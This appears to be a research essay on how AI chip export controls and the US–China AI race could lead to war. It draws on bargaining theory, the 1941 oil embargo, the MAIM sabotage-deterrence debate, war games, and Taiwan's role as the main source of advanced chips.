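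According to Powell, Fearon later showed that such bargaining needn't end in war if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as control of a mountain pass, shifts the balance suddenly. A thousand extra H200s would hardly affect the balance between the United States and China. But if some decisive capability appeared only above a certain amount of compute, the shipment that took a country past that point would cause a sudden shift. No one has shown that such a threshold exists, but a government that believed in one would have good reason to refuse even a modest sale.

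### Expectations of future trade

In *Economic Interdependence and War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland starts with trade. According to *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder, 2015), liberal theorists think trade keeps the peace because war would cut it off. Realists reply that a state dependent on foreign supplies is vulnerable and may try to seize what it needs. Considerable evidence supports each side.

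Copeland argues that peace depends on what leaders expect from future trade. A dependent state that expects its supplies to continue has a strong reason to stay at peace. If it expects to lose them, it may fight before the loss weakens it, even when current trade is high. Copeland also describes a "trade–security dilemma", in which a state arms to protect its supplies, its supplier sees this as a threat and restricts trade, and the state's expectations of future trade fall further. Hu (2021) notes in a Chinese review that the theory assumes states care mainly about security rather than wealth.

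For chips, this would make the direction of American policy more important than the number sold in any one year. Within a year, the United States licensed large sales to China and then restricted Chinese use of foreign data centres, so China can't count on American supplies. But these changes also give it some reason to expect that today's restrictions won't be permanent.

Monteiro and Debs object that the theory doesn't explain how leaders' expectations follow from objective features of the international system. This makes the theory hard to use for prediction, since historians looking back on a war can usually find leaders who were worried about supplies.

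One theory starts from a strong state's control over a weaker one's economy. The weaker state knows that the stronger one can later take part of the return on its investments through tariffs or sanctions, so it invests too little and grows more slowly than it could. If this loss is greater than the cost of war, the states fight, and the weaker one may start the war even while its power is rising. The risk of war is greater if the weaker state has a small economic sphere of influence and if trade institutions do little to restrain the stronger one.

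American chip controls fit the first part of this theory well, because they deliberately limit what China can do with its own money and engineers. China's large home market and domestic chip designers should lower the risk of war, since they make China harder to hold back. The theory also assumes that the winner of a war can then invest as it likes, but a war over chips could leave China with fewer of them.

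### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is the obvious precedent for a war brought on by an export ban. Days after the first chip controls in October 2022, the Washington Examiner's *Biden’s justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* compared them to the embargoes that led Japan to strike before it lost the means to wage war. The writer, a former American diplomat, still thought the controls necessary. No such war has happened in the four years since, but China has kept getting chips by other routes, so the comparison hasn't been fully tested.

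American restrictions on trade with Japan grew in stages, according to Defense Media Network. The United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940. In July, Congress let President Roosevelt restrict exports of goods needed for national defence, and he banned exports of aviation fuel and some kinds of steel and scrap iron. He did not ban all crude oil exports because he hoped the threat of a total ban would restrain Japan.

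The United States stopped selling oil to Japan in the summer of 1941, as Japan moved further into Indochina. Accounts differ on whether Washington planned the full embargo, but Japan faced the same loss of oil either way. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, Dean Acheson, a State Department official, began it while Roosevelt was away, and Roosevelt let it stand, apparently because he feared looking like an appeaser. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from just after the First World War.

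The Honolulu Star-Advertiser summarises Jeffrey Record's study of Japan's decision to attack the United States. Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years. To get American oil again, it would have had to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its forces from China and Indochina, which its leaders considered unacceptable. They decided instead to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor to stop the American fleet from interfering.

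Japan's situation looks a lot like the worked example, because its chances in a war were falling on a known schedule. But the embargo didn't create Japan's war aims. Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and Record calls it a "serial aggressor state", although he also accuses Washington of "grievous miscalculation". The terms for ending the embargo would have required Japan to give up its conquests, and it chose a larger war instead.

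### How chips differ from oil

Oil is gone once a ship has burned it, whereas a country under a chip embargo keeps the chips it has and falls behind only in relative terms. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If the American stock doubled every year and China's stayed the same, that lead would grow to twenty-eight to one in two years. China's stock wouldn't actually stay the same, because China makes some chips and buys others. Japan faced the prospect of running out of fuel, but the pressure on China would come from a widening gap in compute whose military importance is uncertain.

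A chip embargo would mainly affect future weapons, intelligence work and research. Ships and missiles already in service don't need the newest AI chips, whereas a navy can't leave port without fuel. Chinese leaders might worry about losing a war in 2035, but they wouldn't have to fear, as Japan's leaders did in 1941, that their existing forces would soon be unable to fight.

Japan could also hope to use the oilfields it captured, but an invasion of Taiwan might destroy the island's chip factories, and any that survived would still need foreign machines and materials. IAPS argues that the United States can control compute more tightly than it could control oil because chip production is more concentrated. This concentration makes an embargo harder to get around in peacetime, but it also leaves the target fewer places worth conquering.

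Nuclear weapons are probably the most important difference. They make a war between the United States and China more like the case where c is 0.5 than the case where it is 0.1. Powell cites a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, when he expected the Soviet Union to build a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter an attack, but he feared that the permanent expense might force it to consider starting a war at the best moment, which it never did. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a separate cause of war, the cost of deterring a rival indefinitely. That cost could also become a burden in a long race to build data centres.

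*The puzzle of war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that nuclear deterrence has made large wars rarer but not impossible. Leaders may also believe they can keep a war small. A blockade or a limited strike seems to do much less damage than a nuclear exchange, so when leaders decide whether to fight, their estimate of c, the losses from war, may be far too low.

### Whether states fight for resources at all

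The comparison with oil also assumes that states fight for oil, which some scholars doubt. The political scientist Emily Meierding argues in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) that states almost never start major wars to seize oil. An invader may wreck the wells, face resistance from the local population and provoke other countries into retaliating. Oil companies may then be unwilling to invest in the captured fields. These obstacles would be at least as serious for a state trying to seize advanced chip factories, which are more fragile than oil wells and depend on more foreign suppliers. Meierding treats Japan's attack in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as unusual cases, in which leaders who already feared for their survival tried to seize oil as a last resort.

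States can also care about who controls a resource without wanting to take it for themselves. Fearon interprets the American-led war over Kuwait as an attempt to stop Iraq from gaining enough control over oil to dictate terms to countries that needed it. A government might similarly fight to keep a rival from controlling the world's chip supply, even if it had enough chips of its own.

Meierding's argument counts against the idea that a shortage of chips would by itself cause a war of conquest, but less against the idea that an embargo could bring forward a war with other causes. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war, although he doubts that it would have caused the war by itself. The timing matters because a war delayed by ten years may never happen. A new chip embargo would therefore probably be most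 dangerous during a crisis over something else, when the embargoed state's leaders were already asking whether they would do better to fight now or in five years.

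## Attacks on data centres to stop a rival's lead

A government that fears a rival's lead in compute could attack the rival's data centres without starting a full war. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the American research organisation RAND defines a preventive attack as a state's use of armed force, or related means such as cyberattacks, to weaken an adversary before a conflict it expects. An attack on an AI project could target data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models or the people who build them. The attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination, and states have used or considered nearly all of these methods against rivals' weapons programmes.

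An attacker could probably do the most lasting damage by destroying chips. A developer can keep copies of a model in several buildings, but destroyed chips are hard to replace because the factories that make them are at full capacity.

### What makes an attack tempting

Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They assume rapid technical progress and ask how it would affect relations between states. The newsletter Import AI answers their question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". A government that sees AGI as just another useful technology has little reason to launch an attack to stop it.

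Even a government that expects AGI to transform the balance of power would attack only if it believed that its rival was close to building it, that an attack would cause a long delay, and that copying or stealing the rival's work wouldn't be enough to catch up. It would also have to believe it could bear the response.

China's leaders may doubt much of this. Mueller suggests they might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, because they expect China to be better at using it. In that case, destroying American laboratories would be self-defeating, because China would want to spy on them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no foreseeable moment of strategic defeat.

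The leading state may also be tempted to attack, and Burdette and Demelash consider it the more likely attacker. One reason could be that a state with AGI knows what it stands to lose, while a state trying to stop a rival has to act on a forecast.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to show how the two countries could end up sabotaging each other even though both would gain from cooperation. In the simplest version, a one-round game, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate. But each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because the chance to punish a cheat usually helps players cooperate. Cooperation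 becomes possible when the model includes dangers to both countries, such as misuse of AI or its spread to others.

The result depends on the model's payoffs. If sabotage achieved little or led to a damaging war, it would no longer be the better choice and the dilemma would disappear.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. In their view, a state with superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field, could dominate all the others or lose control of the AI, and either outcome would threaten the others' survival. Mazarr quotes their conclusion that "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral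 AI dominance is met with preventive sabotage".

The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The paper argues that MAIM already describes how great powers would behave, and that governments should make it more stable. The threat is supposed to deter states from racing, because a state that expects its project to be wrecked gains nothing by it, so nobody has to carry out the threat.

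Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, reviews the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own probability for each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, although the same logic could apply with the roles reversed or to Russia.

| Claim | Main reason to believe it | Main reason to doubt it | Delaney's probability |
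|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | AI that automates AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one | Nuclear deterrence may survive superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China will attack and delay American AI by at least six months | China couldn't trust Washington to respect its sovereignty afterwards | China may fear retaliation or expect to catch up | About 60% |
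| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | Americans want to avoid nuclear war more than they want dominance | Washington may think China is bluffing or move its AI to protected sites | About 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives Delaney roughly a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will work as described. His figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These numbers are one analyst's judgment, and modest changes to them greatly alter the result. With probabilities of 50, 40 and 40 per cent, the chance that MAIM works falls to 8 per cent.

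Delaney's figures may be compatible with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely, because he counts hacking as an attack. His list of possible attacks begins with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres. Untraceable sabotage would be more severe. China could, for instance, hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections. It could go further by repeatedly assassinating leading researchers, or by firing conventional missiles at data centres and the power grid. The last two steps are tactical nuclear strikes on AI facilities and nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks China would be far less likely to take the severe steps than the mild ones.

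### Where the line would be

A state making a deterrent threat usually specifies what the other side must not do. Mazarr, a critic of MAIM, says AI development offers no obvious threshold at which to attack. The United States could keep adding chips and lengthening training runs without taking a step big enough to provoke China. Self-improvement by AI, which some people propose as the threshold, is also a matter of degree, because developers already use AI in their research.

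Delaney also records replies to the critics, drawing on a response by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One is that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. Another is that small attacks can show where the line is. China could begin with hacking, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

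The comparison with jets is imperfect because an attack on a training run may be harder to recognise. Both sides can follow an aircraft on radar and know who shot it down. A training run takes place inside a building, so if one failed, American officials might not be able to tell whether the cause was Chinese sabotage or an ordinary fault. To work as a warning, an attack would have to be obvious, which would make it harder for China to deny and for Washington to ignore.

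China would also need good intelligence about American AI. Delaney expects China to have it, because American companies probably can't keep Chinese spies out. But he notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so their government could see the data and still misjudge what was coming. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war.

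### How much time an attack would buy

Mazarr and his colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker could also smuggle in drones, as Ukraine did to strike airfields deep inside Russia. But a campaign of that kind against hundreds of American sites would be hard to prepare in secret and almost impossible to deny.

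The American government could also move AI work to hardened underground data centres, or spread training over many sites. Delaney reports the counterargument that compute is still concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage, and that protecting it would take a lot of time and money, which might let China catch up. China could also insert malicious code into American training runs, or just claim that it had, to make the Pentagon distrust its own models.

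By a rough calculation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly 60 per cent of a country's chips to keep its compute below the pre-attack level for six months. This assumes that the country's compute doubles every nine months, about the rate at which Epoch AI estimates that new sales are growing, and that deliveries continue as planned after the attack. Destroying 37 per cent of the chips would reduce the country's compute to its level of six months earlier, but new deliveries would make up the loss in about four months.

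A smaller attack could still do a lot of harm if it hit the one large cluster that was training a frontier model, because the developer would need other chips at short notice. In a shortage, it could get them only by taking them from other users. But most of the world's AI compute has been outside the frontier developers' control, and the US government can order companies to serve a priority customer first. Scarcity therefore makes destroyed chips harder to replace, but it does not make the country's whole AI effort easy to stop. The calculation also assumes that the chip factories keep running, and damage to those would take longer to repair.

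Delaney attributes a delay of years to only one of the attacks he lists, an electromagnetic pulse, which would require nuclear explosions over the United States. It is easier to imagine a government ordering the milder attacks, but it would have much less reason to risk them if it expected to gain only a few months.

### Why critics expect escalation

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other would always have enough weapons left to strike back. MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first. States would watch each other's AI projects with near paranoia, and Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to block the attack, so the leader would have a reason to hurry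 and its rival would have a reason to attack early.

Defenders of MAIM expect an attacker to limit its own AI as well. Delaney argues that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also agree to limit its own, which would make it easier for the United States to slow down. But the United States would need to be able to verify those limits, and China would be offering them just after attacking American property. Delaney also concedes that bombing another country's civilian AI projects, unlike hacking them, is far outside current norms. He adds that strategic thinking can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

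MAIM also leads to odd advice about data centres. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not want the highest level of cybersecurity. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and terrorists to steal a model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from such groups, so their strategy would need security that Chinese intelligence could breach but terrorists could not.

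### Nuclear weapons and the value of a lead

The case for sabotage depends on how much a state could do to its rivals once it had superintelligence. Fearon, who explains war as a failure of bargaining, argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even a large lead wouldn't let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population about 7 per cent the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a much larger arsenal but hasn't been able to make North Korea stop building these weapons.

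AI could end this vulnerability only by letting a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop practically all of them from arriving. Fearon considers both unlikely. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads and hit them all at once, using thousands of pieces of equipment in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command computers from outside networks. A cyberattack that disabled those computers would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

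Perfect missile defence faces similar problems. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that feared its missiles would fail could deliver its bombs another way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon imagines governments smuggling small nuclear devices into a rival's cities. He has no answer to AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the main problem in that case.

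In terms of his earlier theory, nuclear weapons guarantee the weaker state some share of what it has, no matter how far it falls behind in compute, and they keep war highly destructive. Both effects make attacking a rival's data centres less worthwhile.

This guarantee covers only interests important enough to risk nuclear war over. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory that matters less to its opponent, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The prospect of losing these smaller disputes gives a state reason to fear falling behind, but it would not justify a risk as great as large-scale strikes on American soil.

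Better ways to find submarines or intercept missiles could also be dangerous even if they worked imperfectly. Fearon expects states to respond by building more weapons and spreading them out. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

### When leaders are wrong about AI

Even if Fearon is right, a government may attack because it believes otherwise. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect from AI, whether or not those expectations are correct. Enthusiasts for AGI have claimed that it could provide irresistible offensive weapons, protection even from nuclear attack, explosive economic growth and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. A leader who believed all this about a rival's project could conclude that waiting was riskier than attacking.

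Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has little influence over such claims, because companies and individuals seeking investment have good reasons to exaggerate. Import AI describes a related dilemma for government advisers. Warning officials that AI will be very powerful could make a preventive attack more likely, but not telling them seems reckless too.

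Other contributors to the collection disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals have, so a fast and open race could be safer than a slow and secretive one. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security, and he warns that a state may feel forced to strike if it thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail. Openness seems the better part of Kreps's proposal, because speed may shorten the uncertain period but also leaves leaders less time to discover their mistakes.

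### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

Mueller describes three broad ways a defender can avert an attack: by making it likely to fail, by making the attacker's losses too great, or by making peace more attractive to the would-be attacker.

Protection includes air defences, hidden or reinforced buildings, and spare capacity at other sites. It doesn't depend on anyone believing a threat, but most of the money must be spent in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. It may also fail to deter attacks that risk little for the attacker, such as hacking a data centre, which a government may keep trying even when it rarely succeeds. Mueller's category also includes destroying the attacker's weapons before it can use them, which could itself start a war.

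Retaliation can be cheaper, since the United States already pays for a military meant to deter China. But threatening to hit Chinese data centres might not deter China. A country that is losing the race may accept the loss of its own weaker AI sector if its rival loses a stronger one, so the threat would have to involve something else it valued. Nuclear weapons probably deter large attacks, but hardly anyone would believe a threat to use them over a damaged electrical transformer. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, so a state that expects to remain anonymous has less to fear. Small secret attacks are therefore the hardest to deter, though they also tend to do less damage.

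The leading state can try to make an attack unnecessary by reassuring its rival. Mueller compares a China facing decisive defeat in AI with the desperate Japan of 1941. The leader could offer joint research, more openness or a share of the technology. Mueller thinks such rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. The offers also have to be believable, since a government can withdraw technology as easily as it gave it.

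These approaches can undermine one another. Sharing technology may calm a rival while making it better able to attack. Leaving data centres exposed could reassure China that it could respond to American misconduct, but it would also invite the attack that protection is meant to prevent. Private companies own most of these buildings and may object to leaving them exposed or to paying for protection they don't think they need. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in spare capacity and better ways of identifying attackers, because neither gives a country much power to harm others.

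RAND researchers have built two strategies around this idea. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare for new AI-enabled weapons, whoever wins the race. Mazarr wants both governments to promise formally not to attack each other's AI, and to back the promise with better intelligence, continued investment and protection for wider society. His plan assumes that AI will advance in many uneven steps, so no single breakthrough will give one country total dominance. If progress came in a sudden leap, the promise would be much harder to rely on, although protected data centres would still be useful.

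### What war games add

No state is known to have attacked another to stop it reaching AGI, so researchers use games to see how people might decide. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) describes one called Breakwater. Researchers use it to study when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the timing of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The paper offers initial observations and hypotheses from the first plays, which are too preliminary to estimate how likely an attack is.

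Players have launched attacks in Intelligence Rising, an older game that doesn't require them. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), it usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek for four to five hours. Players who think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. This is some evidence that intelligent people find the reasoning for a preventive attack persuasive, at least in a game, where they don't have to live with the retaliation.

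RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games about how the victim of such attacks might respond. Players, including former federal officials, acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China spread propaganda that exploited anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The attacks were part of the scenario, so the games can't show whether China would order them. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. This supports Mueller's doubts about retaliation against small attacks. It also suggests that Washington might blame China for something that angry Americans had done on their own.

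### Data centres as targets in war

Iran's reported strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 differ from preventive attacks on AI, which Mueller distinguishes from attacks on AI facilities during a war about something else. In such a war, a state may want to damage its enemy's economy or pressure its government. A data centre can be a useful target for either purpose even if it contains no AI chips, because banks, government offices and armed forces may depend on its ordinary computing.

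A strike counts as a preventive attack of the kind MAIM describes only if it is meant to stop an opponent from pulling ahead in AI. The Gulf would be a strange place for such an attack because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and even the complete loss of a commercial site in the region would hardly slow American developers. Observers also can't infer the attacker's motive from damage to a building or an interruption of cloud services. An Iranian order to target AI chips in particular would be much better evidence.

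The strikes do bear on whether governments would attack a civilian data centre at all. ThreatBeat's *directors note closing the frontier ai gap* quotes an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point in which Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars call data centres "key terrain" that commanders must be ready to defend. Data centres are large, can't move, and are connected to other critical infrastructure. If attacks on them become common in ordinary wars, a government considering a preventive strike would face a weaker taboo. Delaney similarly argues that once a war over Taiwan had started, further attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish.

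## Taiwan as the place where the chips are made

A strike on data centres would probably set a rival back by only months, because new chips would replace the ones destroyed. Cutting off the supply of new chips could do more lasting harm. Most of them come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which China claims and has said it may take by force. Taiwan's leaders sometimes argue that these factories act as a "silicon shield", protecting the island because an attack would deprive both China and the United States of chips they need. Some critics think the factories never gave much protection, and others think the AI race is turning them into a reason to attack.

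### The silicon shield

The argument starts from the fact that TSMC's customers have almost no other supplier. Its factories are also easy to damage. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, quotes a 2021 warning from a congressional commission on China that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage equipment that takes months or years to repair or replace. Even an invader that tried to spare the factories might therefore stop production for a long time. China would then lose chips that its own industries use, which should discourage it from attacking.

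The United States would lose Taiwan's chips too, which gives it a reason to defend the island. If Beijing expects American forces to intervene, it has to consider the damage from a much larger war. Export controls weaken the direct deterrent to China because they leave it with fewer Taiwanese chips to lose. Chip factories in Arizona also give the United States less reason to intervene.

In 2021, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated the cost of a shutdown of Taiwan's foundries (factories that make chips for other companies). In their extreme case, a year-long shutdown would cost the foundries $42 billion in revenue and the makers of electronic devices $490 billion. Replacing the foundries permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion.

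These figures are now far too low. TSMC alone took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). If device makers still lost about twelve dollars for every dollar of lost foundry revenue, a year without TSMC would cost them more than $2 trillion. This extrapolation is crude because the ratio may differ for AI chips and TSMC earns some of its revenue outside Taiwan.

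A war between the United States and China would cost far more than the loss of the chips. RAND estimated in 2016 that a year of severe fighting would shrink the American economy by 5 to 10 per cent and the Chinese economy by 25 to 35 per cent. Even without a war, sanctions like those on Russia would cost the world over $2.6 trillion, according to an internal Chinese report cited by Defense Priorities. Defense Priorities argues that a chip shortage would be minor by comparison. That argument was reasonable in 2022 but is less clearly so today, because TSMC sells much more than it did then.

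### Why the shield might become a target

In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that American export controls have changed China's incentives. China can't freely buy the best chips made in Taiwan, so it would lose less if the factories stopped. The United States would lose most of its new AI chips. An attack could therefore slow American AI and give China a chance to catch up. This advantage will shrink as TSMC's Arizona plants take over more of the production, so China would have a reason to act early if it wanted to use it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

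Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also stress that politics will matter more to Beijing than chips. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on eventually unifying Taiwan with the mainland, and it would want the island even if it had no chip factories. China also has reasons to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about an army with recent corruption scandals and little combat experience. Its leaders may not believe that artificial general intelligence is close. An opinion article in Townhall (2025) goes further than they do and claims that the prospect of throwing American industry into disarray makes Taiwan more attractive to Beijing.

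Since August 2025, however, the United States has licensed large sales of Nvidia chips to China, and TSMC makes those chips. If China receives them, it has more to lose from a TSMC shutdown than Powers-Riggs and Bresnick assumed. China would probably also lose access to the chips it rents abroad, because Washington would have little reason to allow those rentals during a war over Taiwan.

A shutdown also probably wouldn't let China catch up soon. Suppose all chip deliveries to both countries stopped except Huawei's to China. Given the sevenfold American lead and Huawei's small output in Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would need about forty years to close the gap at its 2026 rate of production, or about five if it doubled its output every year. An attack would therefore stop the American lead from growing but wouldn't quickly remove it. This rough calculation leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers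 and assumes that existing chips keep working and that Huawei can still get memory and machine parts.

### Four aims an attacker could have

An attack's effect on compute would depend on what the attacker wanted to do with the factories. The table shows the likely effects on each side's supply of new chips.

| Aim | New chips for the United States | New chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the factories | Almost none from Taiwan | Almost none from Taiwan unless foreign suppliers cooperate |
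| Destroy the factories | Almost none from Taiwan for years | None from Taiwan, but production in China could continue |
| Blockade the island | Few or none until the blockade ends | Few or none, unless China lets its own orders through |
| Gain control by pressure short of war | Deliveries continue on terms that Beijing can change | Could include TSMC's best chips |

Captured factories would probably be useless to China. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) point out that TSMC needs ASML's lithography machines, which need German light sources and optics, as well as specialty chemicals from Japan and design software that is mostly American. The suppliers' governments could cut off these supplies after an invasion, and ASML and TSMC have reportedly prepared a way to disable the machines remotely. Many of TSMC's engineers might also refuse to work for an occupier. Pham and Scholten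 accept that China would have a strong reason to invade if TSMC could make its chips with Taiwanese inputs alone.

These obstacles don't protect the factories from an attacker that wants to destroy them. If Beijing's aim were to slow American AI, a ruined factory would serve that aim about as well as a working one, and disabling the machines remotely would make bombing them unnecessary.

The same difficulty affects a proposal to deter an invasion by threatening to destroy the factories. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, defends such a threat against Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, who objected that destroying the factories would bring manufacturing around the world to a standstill. He replies that an invasion would do enormous economic damage anyway, and that Flournoy's objection implies that the United States would keep buying chips from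 an occupied Taiwan. His reply is persuasive if China wants the factories, but if China wants to deprive the United States of them, destroying them would achieve that aim.

A blockade would be easier to reverse. China could stop chips from leaving Taiwan, or coal and gas from reaching the island's power stations, and then ease the blockade in return for concessions. Existing data centres would keep running, so the loss would build up gradually. If the world's stock of AI compute would otherwise double every nine months, it would miss about 8 per cent growth for each month without new chips. A short blockade would therefore do little to slow AI, but it could frighten chip buyers into demanding a settlement.

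*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a scenario in which China tries to gain control of TSMC without invading Taiwan. In May 2027, China begins intermittent live-fire exercises around the island and makes ships stop for inspection on the Chinese side. It promises safe passage for TSMC's supplies, its deliveries to customers, and fuel for the power stations that supply its factories. Insurers still warn ships to stay away, food and fuel run low, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. In August, Chinese state-backed companies offer to buy 51 per cent of TSMC, and Beijing offers to protect traffic to the island if the company accepts.

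Such a purchase would be the best outcome for China's access to computing power, because China could get TSMC's most advanced chips and influence who else received them. American allies might keep supplying the factories, since halting production would hurt their own economies. The United States would have to decide whether to fire first in response to what Beijing called an exercise.

Collins and Erickson consider this scenario unlikely. TSMC's workers could leave, work slowly or quietly sabotage the machines. Taiwan's government could prepare by taking a "golden share", which would let it veto a takeover. American authorities might also refuse to recognise share sales made under military pressure.

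Defense Priorities traces the description of the silicon shield as a "double-edged sword", meaning that China might try to take the factories because it depends on them, to *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2022 CNAS report on a war game about competition over semiconductors. Defense Priorities also reports that in games of a wider war with China, the United States tends to lose and the fighting tends to escalate rapidly. The comments it cites date from 2019 and 2020, so they describe older forces and plans. If Chinese leaders expect the same outcome, the prospect of American intervention may deter them less than supporters of the silicon shield argument assume.

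### How much production has left Taiwan

TSMC is expanding quickly in Arizona, but the newest chips still come mainly from Taiwan. Its first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024 and is now profitable. TSMC is installing equipment in the second fab and plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that equipment for the third will arrive in September 2027. Work on the fourth is at an early stage, and TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), TSMC plans to build ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre in total, for $265 billion.

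Reports disagree about what TSMC's second Arizona fab will make. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) says 2-nanometre chips, while TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) says 3-nanometre chips, the type used in Nvidia's Vera Rubin. If TrendForce is right, Arizona will start making 3-nanometre chips in volume in late 2027. Until then, an attack on Taiwan would cut off most of the logic dies for new American AI chips, although Arizona could still make older ones.

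Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that chips TSMC makes in Arizona have to be shipped to Taiwan for advanced packaging, because the company does all of that work in Asia. TSMC and the American firm Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to expand packaging in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). Until U.S. plants that can do this packaging are running, a blockade of Taiwan could hold up even AI chips made in Arizona.

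Chip designers are also looking for packaging companies other than TSMC, but this won't necessarily make them less dependent on Taiwan. NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive* reports that Nvidia is providing billions of dollars to expand packaging at SPIL, and that AMD and Broadcom are working with Powertech. SPIL and Powertech are both Taiwanese. Intel, TSMC's main rival in packaging, could give American customers an alternative.

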